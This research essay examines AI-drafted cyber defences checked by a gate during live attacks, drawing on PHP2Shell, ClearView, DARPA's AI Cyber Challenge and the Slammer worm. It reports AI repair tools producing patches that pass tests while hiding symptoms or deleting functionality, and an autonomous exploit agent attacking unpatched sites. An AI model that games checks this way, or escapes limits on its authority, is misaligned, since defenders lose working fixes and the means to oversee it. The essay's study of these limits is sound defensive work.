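# AI-Written Defences During an Attack: Drafting New Countermeasures and Checking Them in Time

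## What it means to write a defence during an attack

In-crisis synthesis is the drafting of a new defence while an attack is under way. Defenders usually work from a playbook, a fixed set of responses written and checked before any attack. Some attacks fit nothing in the playbook, and one proposal is to have an AI system draft a countermeasure for them. A countermeasure is any change intended to stop or limit the attack, such as a traffic filter, a software patch, a drug or a control action. The draft takes effect only after it passes a gate, a check by a machine or a person. The hope is that defenders gain the speed of an AI without letting it do whatever it judges useful.

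### From detection to withdrawal

In October 2026, at least one attacker knew about a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, before defenders did. The flaw, one of a pair nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The public announcement and the fix both came on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review of that month by the security firm Hacktron. Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that attract attackers) had recorded an attempt on 17 October, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker got the details so early. Attackers later used PHP2Shell together with a second flaw to take full control of firewalls whose management pages run on PHP. The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026) puts the count at 25 systems.

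Suppose an online shop came under this attack on 18 October. There was no patch, and the shop's playbook had no filter for the flaw because nobody had described it yet. F5, a company that sells web filters, points out that broad rules against whole classes of attack often block an attempt before anyone writes a specific rule, but suppose this attack got through.

The operators first have to detect the attack without a description of it. Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (2026), a notice to customers of another filtering company, lists denial of service and code execution among the possible effects, so the first sign might be a run of crashing PHP processes. The operators then contain the damage with a holding action, a crude response that they approved in advance, such as taking the site offline, which stops the attacker but also stops sales. PHP's developers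 recommended a milder holding action for a separate flaw that still had no fix when Hacktron wrote. They advised switching off one upload-tracking feature on servers with a certain unusual configuration.

Diagnosis means finding out which requests reach the flaw and what they have in common. This is difficult with PHP2Shell, where an attack built for one server rarely works on another because the memory layout depends on the PHP build, the loaded extensions and the application in front of it. Attack traffic from another site may therefore look different from the shop's, and a filter that matches one attacker's exact bytes could miss the next attacker.

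Defenders can draft a useful response only after that. The lasting repair is a change to PHP itself, but F5 notes that a company can usually update its web filters far faster than its application code. The first draft is therefore more likely to be a "virtual patch", a filter rule that blocks requests aimed at the flaw without changing the faulty code. Fastly wrote one such rule to cover both PHP flaws once they were public.

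The gate checks the draft against a specification, an exact statement of what the countermeasure must and must not do. The shop's filter must block every request that triggers the flaw and let ordinary orders through. The second requirement is hard to state exactly because nobody has a list of all ordinary orders.

After checking a defence, engineers deploy it, watch it and, if something goes wrong, withdraw it. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and filters traffic for many websites, published a minute-by-minute account of these steps going badly. In December 2025 its engineers were defending customers against a newly announced flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. The work was urgent because, as Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* explains, a single crafted request could run code on a vulnerable server without a login. The filter could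 inspect only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, so the engineers began raising that limit to one megabyte, a few machines at a time. An internal tool for testing filter rules could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

The change went out at 08:47 and was everywhere by 08:48. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, it triggered a bug that turned requests into error pages for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. After automated alerts, Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50. Reverting the change took only a minute, but engineers didn't start until 09:11, 21 minutes after the declaration. People did all of this without AI drafting anything, and the attackers had no part in the outage. The change that caused it was a side adjustment that nobody would have thought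 of as the defence, so a gate that inspects only the filter rule would have missed it.

### Active shields and computer immune systems

People have wanted defences that respond on their own for several decades. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler worried about microscopic machines that copy themselves and get loose. He proposed countering them with other machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, and he called such an automated defence an "active shield" to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Later in the book he widened the term to "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening". His example was a system in orbit that would fire only on massed missile launches, whoever launched them, without a general commanding it from day to day.

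Drexler conceded that a dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He looked to automated engineering to close the gap. If machines could do design work a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would give defenders the equivalent of a million years of engineering. He wanted them to use that lead before any attack, with rival teams testing threats and shields against each other in sealed laboratories. His plan was closer to preparing an enormous playbook than to writing defences during an attack. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later revived the idea but called for multiple shields that watch one another, because a single shield strong enough to protect everyone would be dangerous if it went wrong.

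Computer scientists took up the comparison with immunity in the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997), in *Computer Immunology*, observed that the immune system would be far less effective if it protected people only from diseases they had been vaccinated against. The body responds to a familiar infection quickly from memory, and to a new one more slowly by evolving new detectors. A playbook and in-crisis synthesis differ in nearly the same way, including in speed.

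Their own experiments dealt with detection. They recorded short sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and built a database of the normal sequences for each of three Unix programs. During several common intrusions, between 1% and 20% of the sequences generally failed to match the database. The method could flag previously unseen intrusions, though the analysis ran after the event and they called the results preliminary. They also said they would rather miss some attacks at one layer of defence than raise false alarms, which resemble autoimmune disease in the body, because another layer might catch the missed attacks.

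IBM went further and automated the response. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart et al., 1995) reported a prototype, and *Blueprint for a computer immune system* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) set out the whole process. At the time, a virus took several months to spread around the world, about as long as customers took to receive updates. The IBM group expected the internet to speed up the spread by several orders of magnitude. They reasoned that defenders would have to take people out of the response once viruses could copy themselves without human help.

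In their design, software on a customer's computer noticed a suspicious program and sent a sample to a laboratory. There the system induced the virus to infect decoy files. It compared each infected decoy with its clean original to find the bytes that the virus always added, and chose from these a signature, a string of typically 16 to 24 bytes for recognising the virus. It also derived instructions for removing the virus and restoring the host program. After automatic tests, the laboratory sent the result back to the customer. Once a sample had arrived, the work on a 1997 computer took less than two minutes for most viruses that infect program files and roughly five for those that hide in documents.

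This is the closest early precedent for the design discussed here, and it worked partly because the problem was narrow. Every countermeasure had the same form, a signature plus removal instructions, and only the contents were new, so the designers could decide in advance what a good one looked like. If an AI may propose a filter one day and a change to a valve setting the next, its gate has to check much more varied countermeasures.

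### What different checks establish

A test shows that a countermeasure behaved correctly on the inputs chosen for it. IBM's system tested each new signature against all the captured samples of the virus, then checked it for false alarms on a collection of about 20,000 ordinary programs. This is good evidence about programs like those in the collection, but weaker evidence about others. Long experience with a tool has the same limit. Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure when they switched off their testing tool, using a mechanism they had used in earlier incidents. But nobody had applied that mechanism to this type of rule before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

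Defenders can try a countermeasure in a simulation of the system and its surroundings. They can watch a virus spread, or a power grid lose a line, without anyone getting hurt. What they learn applies to the real system only as far as the simulation resembles it. The IBM group ran viruses in a software imitation of a PC, which isolated them and logged their behaviour in detail. But the group called high-quality imitation of a PC nearly impossible, and theirs could run only programs written for an old mode of an old processor.

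A formal proof is a mathematical argument that the countermeasure meets its specification for every input, including those nobody thought to try. It is written so that a small program, the trusted checker, can verify it line by line. Ordinary programming already uses a modest version of this in strong type systems. Cloudflare's outage came from code that looked up a value in an object that did not exist, and the company noted that languages with such type systems rule out this kind of error before the program runs. The newer version of its software, written in one of these languages, did not fail. But a proof covers only what the specification states, so a filter proven never to crash may still turn away every customer.

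Human review is the least exact of these checks, but it is the only one that lets someone question the specification itself. An approval means that one person, with the knowledge and time they had, saw no reason to refuse. An experienced engineer may remember that the shop's Friday sale will make orders look strange, which no one wrote into the specification, but cannot trace a thousand-line patch through every case. Kephart and colleagues insisted that administrators must always be able to control by hand whether an update reached their machines, though they expected more and more administrators to let updates through automatically over time.

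### How much the AI may do

Skill at drafting and permission to act are separate things, and a defender can grant the second in different amounts:

- Veto only: the AI may block an action that someone else proposes, and may start none.
- Playbook only: the AI may choose and trigger responses from the prepared playbook.
- Synthesis behind a gate: the AI may draft new countermeasures, which take effect only if the gate approves them.
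- Open authority: the AI may take any action it judges useful, with no check before it takes effect.

Web filtering companies already offer their customers a choice of this sort, with the company in the place of the AI. Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-111497 (Node2Shell, HTTP2Shell)* (2026) announced a rule against another flaw from the same month. Fastly switched the rule on for customers who had already opted in to automatic patching, while everyone else had to switch it on by hand. Customers could also choose whether the rule blocked suspect requests or only logged them. Cloudflare, by contrast, set its new rules against the React flaw to block by default.

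### The argument in six premises

The argument for letting an AI write new defences during an attack, but requiring each to pass a check before use, is that this can restore protection against an attack nobody foresaw without giving the AI unlimited authority to act. The argument rests on six premises.

1. AI can draft working responses to unfamiliar attacks, where no earlier answer needs only small changes.
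2. Drafting and checking fit within the attack timescale, the time from the start of an attack to harm that nobody can any longer prevent or reverse. The sum includes verification latency, the wait between a finished draft and the gate's decision.
3. The specification captures what matters, including the ordinary activity that the countermeasure must leave alone.
4. The gate, whether proof, trial or human, catches bad drafts.
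5. Attackers cannot turn the process against the defender, for instance by staging an attack so that the response to it shuts out legitimate users.
6. The AI's authority stays limited, in practice as well as on paper, and after the emergency as well as during it.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the first or second is false, the defender is left with the holding action and has mainly lost time, along with any other preparations they skipped because they expected a quick draft. If the third or fourth is false, the outcome is worse, because a harmful change goes out with official approval. If the fifth is false, an attacker can deliberately get such a change approved. If the sixth is false, the gate no longer controls what the AI may do.

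The second and fourth premises are also in tension. A defender can nearly always make a check stricter by taking longer over it, with more test cases or another reviewer, but every added minute uses up some of the attack timescale. A good holding action eases this tension by slowing the harm while the check runs, but the shop that has gone offline keeps losing orders in the meantime.

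## Can AI draft a working response to an unfamiliar attack?

The easiest countermeasure to draft is one that blocks an input, such as the online shop's web filter. Its author has to recognise the attack but doesn't need to know what is wrong with the program. Disabling a feature takes more knowledge, because the author must find out which part of the program the attack reaches. It also takes that part away from every user. Repairing the flaw is hardest, because the author has to work out why the program misbehaves and change it without breaking anything else.

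Most of the experiments on premise 1 concern repair, which is harder than the task the online shop's operators faced, since a filter would have been enough for them. But the AI usually had the program's code and an input that reliably crashed it, which made the work easier.

### ClearView

An early experiment in drafting defences during an attack took place at MIT in February 2008. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patched a running Windows program without its source code or human help.

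Before any attack, ClearView monitored the program as it ran normally and recorded invariants, which are rules that always held. It used three kinds in the exercise. The first lists every value a variable took (v is one of c₁, c₂, … cₙ) and can record which functions an instruction normally calls. The second gives a variable's minimum value (c ≤ v), and the third records that one variable never exceeds another (v₁ ≤ v₂).

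Two monitors looked for failures. Memory Firewall, a commercial product, detected when the program tried to jump to code it should not run. Heap Guard placed marker values at the edges of memory blocks and detected out-of-bounds writes that overwrote them. As a stopgap, either monitor shut the program down before the attacker's code could run, which limited the harm to the user losing the browser for a while.

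After the first failure, ClearView looked up the invariants near where it occurred and installed small patches that only checked whether they held. The attack then had to happen twice more. If an invariant held in all normal runs but broke just before each failure, it was probably related to the error, so ClearView wrote candidate patches to enforce it. If a length had dropped below its minimum, the patch raised it to the minimum. If the program was about to call an unknown function, the patch could call a known one instead, skip the call, or return early from the surrounding procedure.

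ClearView tried the candidates one at a time and gave each a score of (s − f) + b, where s is the number of successes, f the number of failures and b a bonus for a candidate that had never failed. A trial counted as a success once the program had run for ten seconds without failing or crashing. If the patch failed later, its score fell and the search resumed. ClearView had no gate in the strict sense, because it applied each candidate to a working program and then checked it by watching what happened, with the monitors still running in case it went wrong.

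DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, hired the company Sparta to attack ClearView. Months earlier, Sparta's eleven engineers had received ClearView's source code, design documents and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They wrote ten exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser, each of which ran the attacker's code on an unprotected copy. ClearView blocked all ten. For seven of them, it also found a patch during the exercise that kept Firefox running through the attack. The patched browser then displayed 57 ordinary web pages chosen by the attackers, who could see no difference from the original. The attackers also tried to make ClearView produce a patch that would harm Firefox, but failed.

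ClearView later produced patches for two more exploits after small changes to its setup. For one, it had to search one procedure further up the call chain, and for the other it needed more example pages to learn from. It could not patch the last exploit because the relevant rule involved a sum of several lengths, and ClearView could only compare two quantities. It tried seven candidate patches for that exploit over 28 minutes, and all of them failed.

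On average, ClearView took 4.9 minutes and 5.4 runs of the program to find a successful patch. These averages match the paper's per-exploit figures only if they include the two patches found after the exercise. For comparison, Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for human maintainers to develop and distribute a security fix.

In exploit 290162, numbered after its entry in Firefox's bug tracker, a web page's script built an object and filled it with malicious code. Firefox failed to check the object's type and eventually called that code. ClearView, an automatic patching system, had learned which functions the instruction making that call normally called, and its first patch called one of those instead.

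| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Replay the attack until a monitor detects it | 27.1 |
| Build the patches that check invariants | 9.8 |
| Install them | 7.8 |
| Replay the attack twice and record which invariants break | 47.7 |
| Build the candidate repairs | 10.9 |
| Install them | 8.4 |
| Run Firefox with the first candidate, including the ten-second trial | 32.6 |
| **Total** | **144.3** |

Running Firefox took 107 of the 144 seconds, much of it spent starting the browser under the monitoring software. Building all the patches took 21 seconds. Perkins and colleagues estimated that better engineering could cut the whole process to tens of seconds.

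Ten seconds without a crash is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined ClearView's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They agreed that nine of the ten exploits had a successful patch, and judged at least four of those nine patches correct. Four is a minimum, so the other five were not necessarily wrong. Martin Rinard co-wrote both papers, so the review was not independent. A patch can work without being correct. For example, one exploit made Firefox compute a negative length for a piece of text. ClearView's patch set the length to one and carried on, while the Firefox developers' fix logged an error and abandoned the copy.

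ClearView was also partly prepared for these attacks. It had learned its invariants from twelve web pages that exercised features related to known Firefox flaws, and only in the relevant parts of the program. Recording everything would have taken a long time, since learning made those pages load about 300 times more slowly. Sparta's engineers were free to use new flaws, but the preparation already covered likely places to find them. The kinds of invariant and the ways of enforcing them were also fixed, so ClearView filled in a known template, as IBM's system had done with virus signatures a decade earlier.

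### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Large language models can write any change to a program, rather than choosing from a fixed list of repairs. DARPA tested them in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects where the organisers had planted flaws. The systems had to find each flaw, produce an input that triggered it and write a patch. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

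The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per competition task.

Published accounts give the number of planted flaws as either 70 or 63. DARPA first gave 70 and later corrected it. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic analysis of the contest based on the organisers' database, lists 63, of which 40 were in C programs and 23 in Java. The teams patched 43 flaws, or 68% of those planted. One sentence in DARPA's announcement applies the 68% to the flaws that teams had found, but they found 54 and so patched 80% of them.

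The $152 also leaves out most of the spending that produced the 43 patches, so it isn't the price of a patch. Zhang and colleagues' figures for cloud and model spending add up to about $355,000 across the seven teams, or more than $8,000 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That total includes the cost of searching for flaws and of several teams fixing the same one, so a single defender with a known flaw would pay far less.

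The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and twelve in Java, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, ten in C and fifteen in Java, of which the teams patched 12. By the later count, the systems repaired about half of the real flaws they found, compared with four-fifths of the planted ones. The samples are small, and many of the real flaws involved programs running out of memory or stack space, which may be hard to repair for reasons unrelated to novelty.

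The planted flaws were mostly new, so a model could not have memorised their fixes, but the organisers had based them on past flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple AI agents the code, a triggering input and a crash report for each flaw. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Between them they correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws, mostly textbook cases such as a missing check on the size of an input. The contest systems correctly patched 16 flaws that both agents had failed to fix, including some where the crash report pointed to the wrong file.

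They did worse when the program gave few clues. Neither the teams nor the two agents produced a valid patch for seven of the Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, where the program never finishes and so leaves little trace of where it went wrong. An attack on an unfamiliar weakness could easily look like this at first, with a slow server and no crash to examine.

Some failures had little to do with the AI's ability to write patches. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. The winning system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and compiling Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, took up most of that time. The system ran out of time on one Wireshark flaw that one of its component agents could patch in the laboratory.

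### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it removes the flaw and preserves the program's proper behaviour, including behaviour that no test covers. The difference matters during an attack because a quick automatic check can usually show only that a patch is plausible.

Qi and colleagues showed how large the gap between passing tests and fixing the defect could be with older repair tools. GenProg, the best known, made random edits to a program and kept those that passed its tests. Its developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues found plausible patches for only 18, partly because some tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code and had ignored its output. They judged just two correct. Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality, and some patches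 from the tools they studied introduced new security holes. They also built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects.

Language models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, fixed 53 flaws with patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but two human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws. The other agent, MultiRetrieval, a small program built specially for security patches, did slightly worse.

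Some rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. Another patch introduced a memory leak. Finding these mistakes took two person-weeks, which is more than defenders can spare during an attack.

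In the contest itself, about half of the 202 patches that counted towards the teams' accuracy were accurate. Team Atlanta, the winner, was right on 84% of 37 patches, while two other teams submitted 60 or more each and were right on less than a third. Some of the rejected patches stopped the flaw but were redundant, because the organisers credited only the smallest set of patches that covered everything. The organisers also tested each patch against triggering inputs from all the teams, more than a lone defender would have. Shellphish, a team of academic researchers, had all 11 of its patches accepted. Before submitting a patch, its system ran the patched program on random variations of inputs for five minutes, a technique known as fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues think this helped, but note that the flaws it patched may have been easier.

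More recent models do better. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with their own system, Kumushi, on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. Both ran on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. A patch counted as plausible if it stopped the original crash, passed the project's tests and survived twelve hours of fuzzing. Three people with security research experience then judged whether the patch fixed the root cause or only a symptom, without knowing which system had written it.

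| Drafting system | Source | Flaws | With a plausible patch | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Qi and colleagues | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| MultiRetrieval | Zhang and colleagues | 63 | 57 | 31 |
| Claude Code | Zhang and colleagues | 63 | 53 | 33 |
| Codex | Wang and colleagues | 178 | 153 | 119 |
| Kumushi | Wang and colleagues | 178 | 152 | 129 |

These rows are not directly comparable, since the flaws and tests differ and the last two rows count root-cause repairs. The twelve hours of fuzzing also make the newer systems look better. A defender in a hurry would skip that step and accept another 21 patches from Codex and 23 from Kumushi, all of which failed under fuzzing. Of the patches accepted without fuzzing, only 68% of Codex's and 74% of Kumushi's would repair the root cause.

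Kumushi's higher count comes from its preparation. It mutates the crashing input to produce many variants that also crash the program, and records which functions run before each crash. It then ranks the functions by how much evidence connects them to the failure and gives the model the top 20 before the model starts writing a patch. This helped with libsndfile, a library for reading audio files. A malformed file could declare a block size that did not fit its number of channels, which made the decoder write past the end of a buffer. With Kumushi's patch, the library rejected such files when it read the header. Codex had worked out the same condition at one point, but its final patch mainly guarded the individual writes in the decoder.

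However, Wang and colleagues allowed twelve hours of fuzzing per flaw just to generate the variants, so Kumushi in this form is better suited to a backlog of known bugs than to an emergency. Kumushi also made unrelated changes in 28% of its plausible patches, compared with 22% for Codex, and a human reviewer would have to read those changes too.

A patch that fixes only the symptom can still be a good temporary countermeasure. If guarding the writes in libsndfile stops the current attack, the defender gains time to repair the underlying flaw. But people may treat the flaw as fixed while attackers can still reach it by another route. The twelve-hour fuzzing test gives some protection against this, but a person who studies the patch may find a route that random variations missed.

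### Repair without a crash to work from

In all these tests of language models except the contest, the researchers gave the AI an input that reproduced the failure. Defenders often lack such an input. In *EviRepair*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 230 published flaws in programs written in Go, Python and JavaScript, giving it only the code and a description of each flaw. They then used hidden tests to check whether its patches worked.

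The EviRepair system divides the diagnosis among several AI agents. One traces how an attacker's input could reach the vulnerable code. A second tries to build a working demonstration of the flaw, and a third works out which inputs the repaired program must reject and which it must still accept. A reviewing agent reruns the demonstration and sends the others back if their findings conflict. It is not allowed to count agreement between agents as evidence. Another agent writes the patch only after this review, and a separate reviewer checks the patch without seeing the writer's reasoning.

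Averaged over three language models, EviRepair passed the hidden tests on 79% of the flaws, compared with 70% for Codex and 72% for OpenCode, another programming tool. With the strongest of the three models, EviRepair reached 89% and OpenCode 88%. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the model, with EviRepair's elaborate procedure helping weaker models more. EviRepair's largest gains came on flaws in how software checks who is allowed to do what, where a good patch depends on knowing which requests are legitimate.

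These are rates of plausible patches, since nobody reviewed them by hand. The flaws were public and the collection dates from 2025, so some fixes may have been in the models' training data. Shi and colleagues switched off network access to stop the systems from looking up the answers, but this doesn't remove anything a model has already learned. They allowed the systems up to five hours per flaw.

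The online shop would have had something like a written description once PHP's developers announced the flaw on 21 October. On 18 October, the day of the imagined attack, it would have had only PHP's source code and possibly some captured traffic. A live attack helps the defender by repeatedly supplying the input that causes the failure, and ClearView exploited this. But the defender needs a monitor that recognises the failure, and ClearView's monitors could detect only two kinds. If an attacker steals data through requests that look normal and cause no crash, the AI has no failure to reproduce.

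### Known kinds of flaw and live opponents

The results support premise 1 well when an unfamiliar attack exploits a familiar kind of software mistake, such as a missing size check in a program the AI has never had to repair. That probably covers a large share of real attacks, including many that completely surprise their victims. There is much less evidence that the premise holds for new kinds of mistake, partly because researchers build their tests from past flaws. They also prefer flaws that cause a clear crash, since those make it easy to tell whether a patch has worked.

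None of the tests of language models included an opponent trying to get past the new patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the planted flaws stayed in place until a system found them. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams did attack one another's programs, but the programs were specially written for a simplified operating system, and language models of this kind did not yet exist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack their competitors' patches.

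ClearView did face human attackers, though under rules that favoured it. In the main series, Sparta's engineers launched each attack only after ClearView had finished responding to the previous one. For three of the flaws, they also alternated between versions of an exploit written to reach the same flaw by slightly different means. ClearView arrived at the same patch after the same number of attacks as it had against a single version, and the patch then stopped every version. An attacker who noticed the patch could move to a different flaw, and ClearView would have to start again with the first crash.

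## How much time a cyberattack leaves

Premise 2 is a claim about time. A new countermeasure can prevent the harm only if

detection + drafting + checking + deployment < attack timescale.

Detection time runs from the start of the attack until someone notices it. Drafting time includes diagnosis. Checking time is the verification latency. Deployment time runs from the gate's decision until the countermeasure works on every system that needs it.

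Drafting time is the best measured. ClearView took 4.9 minutes on average to find a successful patch, and the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge took 45 minutes to submit one. Both figures include some testing, so it is hard to tell how long verification takes on its own. Verification time also depends on how much assurance the defender wants. ClearView tried each patch for ten seconds, while Wang and colleagues fuzzed theirs for twelve hours. Deployment can take as little as a minute, as it did for Cloudflare's faulty change, though companies often roll out changes slowly on purpose. Detection times usually come from investigators who reconstruct an attack from logs afterwards.

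The attack timescale is the hardest to measure because it depends on the kind of harm. Nobody can take back stolen data, so for theft the time runs out when the attacker copies it. If an attacker encrypts a company's files, the company has longer if it can restore them from good backups. A single intrusion can therefore have several timescales. An attacker might steal passwords within five minutes and still not have reached the customer records that evening.

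### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, is the hardest known case for premise 2. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and Slammer infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The whole worm fitted into one network packet of 404 bytes. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, did wait for replies, and the number of machines it infected doubled about every 37 minutes.

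Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated Slammer's doubling time from traffic that reached monitored networks. In the first minute it was 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. If N₀ machines are infected at the start and nothing slows the worm, the number after t seconds is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/8.5).

| Time | Doublings | Infected machines for each one at the start |
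|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.1 | 133 |
| 144 seconds (ClearView's time for exploit 290162) | 16.9 | 126,000 |
| 5 minutes | 35.3 | 42 billion |

The last figure is impossible, since the internet had only about 4.3 billion addresses and Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. At a constant 8.5 seconds per doubling, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 18 seconds, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. It reached its full rate of 55 million probes a second after about three minutes and had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

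Even ClearView, at its average of 4.9 minutes, would have produced a patch only after the worm had reached full speed. The patch would then have had to reach tens of thousands of machines with different owners, over networks that the worm was congesting. Some machines might still have been uninfected, but most of the time to protect them would have passed. A draft that took 45 minutes would have arrived more than half an hour after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. One packet was enough to infect a server, so each server's defence had to be in place by the time that packet arrived.

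People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel that the vulnerable service used. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explained in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the filters reduced the congestion but did not limit the spread. They also noted that the defenders were lucky, because few important services used that port. If Slammer had attacked web servers through their usual port, the same filter could have done more harm than the worm.

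Slammer is a test case only for the speed of a response, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months earlier. The worm carried no destructive code and did its damage through congestion, which disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's data terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a worm that stopped probing after ten minutes could have left copies hidden on 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified.

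They concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. At Slammer's speed, an automatic defence has to be prepared beforehand. For example, they recommended limiting how much of a network's capacity a few machines could use. Such a limit needs no diagnosis, because it works the same way whatever flaw the worm exploits.

### Buying time with a holding action

A holding action splits the time condition into two easier ones. The defender must detect the attack and take the holding action before the attack does irreversible harm. The defender must then draft, check and deploy a countermeasure before the loss of service becomes intolerable. If a company can survive a day offline and disconnects in time, it has a day to write, check and deploy its repair before restoring service, even if the attacker would have needed only ten minutes to do irreversible harm.

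Disconnecting systems during an attack can leave customers without service for days. On 25 November 2026, an attacker entered the systems of EasyEquities, a South African investment platform with 3.2 million registered users. Its owner disconnected the affected servers, and customers could not trade for seven days. The company estimated that the attacker had looked up or targeted about 500 accounts, according to Head Topics' *EasyEquities Cyber Attack Forensics Delayed by Insurer Protocols*. Disconnection may have kept that number low, but most customers who lost access were not targets. Executives attributed much of the delay to the insurer's procedure for appointing forensic investigators, and admitted that replacing the platform's security keys was harder than expected. Drafting countermeasures faster would not have solved either problem.

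Itai Goldman, co-founder of Miggo Security, argued in a column for SC Media that companies should treat "unpatched and mitigated" as a separate state from "unpatched and exposed". He imagined two companies that both take four days to install a patch. If one blocks the attacker's route after four hours, it is much safer, yet the usual statistic, time to patch, is the same for both. Goldman would also measure the time until risk falls, and would count risk as reduced only once the team had tested the block against the known attack, some variants of it and ordinary use.

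That last requirement brings back some of the verification latency that a holding action is meant to avoid. Taking a server offline needs little checking during an attack because everyone knows what it does. A filter for one kind of request keeps the service running but may miss attacks or block customers. A filter written during the attack is itself a drafted countermeasure, so it must pass a gate before deployment.

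Defenders can start with a broad filter and replace it with a precise one. In April 2026, the makers of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, announced a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login. R-fx Networks (2026) started with broad filter rules. The patched version of cPanel came out about four hours after the announcement. That evening, R-fx engineers took it apart to find the exact flaw, then replaced the broad rules with precise ones. A working exploit became public 27 hours after the announcement. R-fx Networks reported that there were attempts on servers with defences in place by then, but none of the later stages of an attack. This is the company's own account, and well-defended servers may differ from others in other ways. The case does show people drafting a specific filter in an evening while a cruder one protected the servers.

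### From disclosure to attack

Many timings that security companies publish measure how soon attackers use a flaw after its announcement. This interval is warning time, during which defenders can do some drafting and checking early. It ends when the attack begins, so it is not part of the time condition.

Defenders had very little warning of attacks on PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws in the earlier example of the online shop. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, said that the first reported attempts to exploit it came 19 minutes after disclosure, though they may not have succeeded (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Defenders had even less warning than that, because Amazon had recorded an attempt four days earlier. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* recounts that a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were public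 before the official fix. In the following days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared that did not work, and defenders had to test them to rule them out. Anyone drafting a filter from published examples would have had to do the same.

Patches help attackers because the changed lines of code point to the flaw. In May 2026, the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, announced that they would release a critical fix. Goldman's team prepared for it and had Claude Code watch the public code for changes. He wrote in SC Media that they had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch came out, though Claude got stuck once and needed a researcher's help. Goldman estimated that an expert without AI would have taken at least a couple of days. Nobody was attacked with the exploit, so the 51 minutes covers only the time a prepared team took to build it.

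On 17 July 2026, WordPress, another system for running websites, released an emergency fix about 90 minutes after the corrected code had appeared in its public repository. Patchstack, a company that monitors attacks on such sites, recorded the first real attack attempts roughly 90 minutes after the release. Attackers watching the repository therefore had about three hours to prepare, while most site owners had at most about 90 minutes to install the fix.

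In November 2026, Google reported an AI system that did this work without a person in the loop. Its researchers found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. It compared versions of popular website software from before and after a fix, worked out what had changed, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version. It ran day and night, according to Hindustan Times, which also reports that India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix known, actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Attacks on both PHP2Shell and the WordPress flaw began well within 12 hours.

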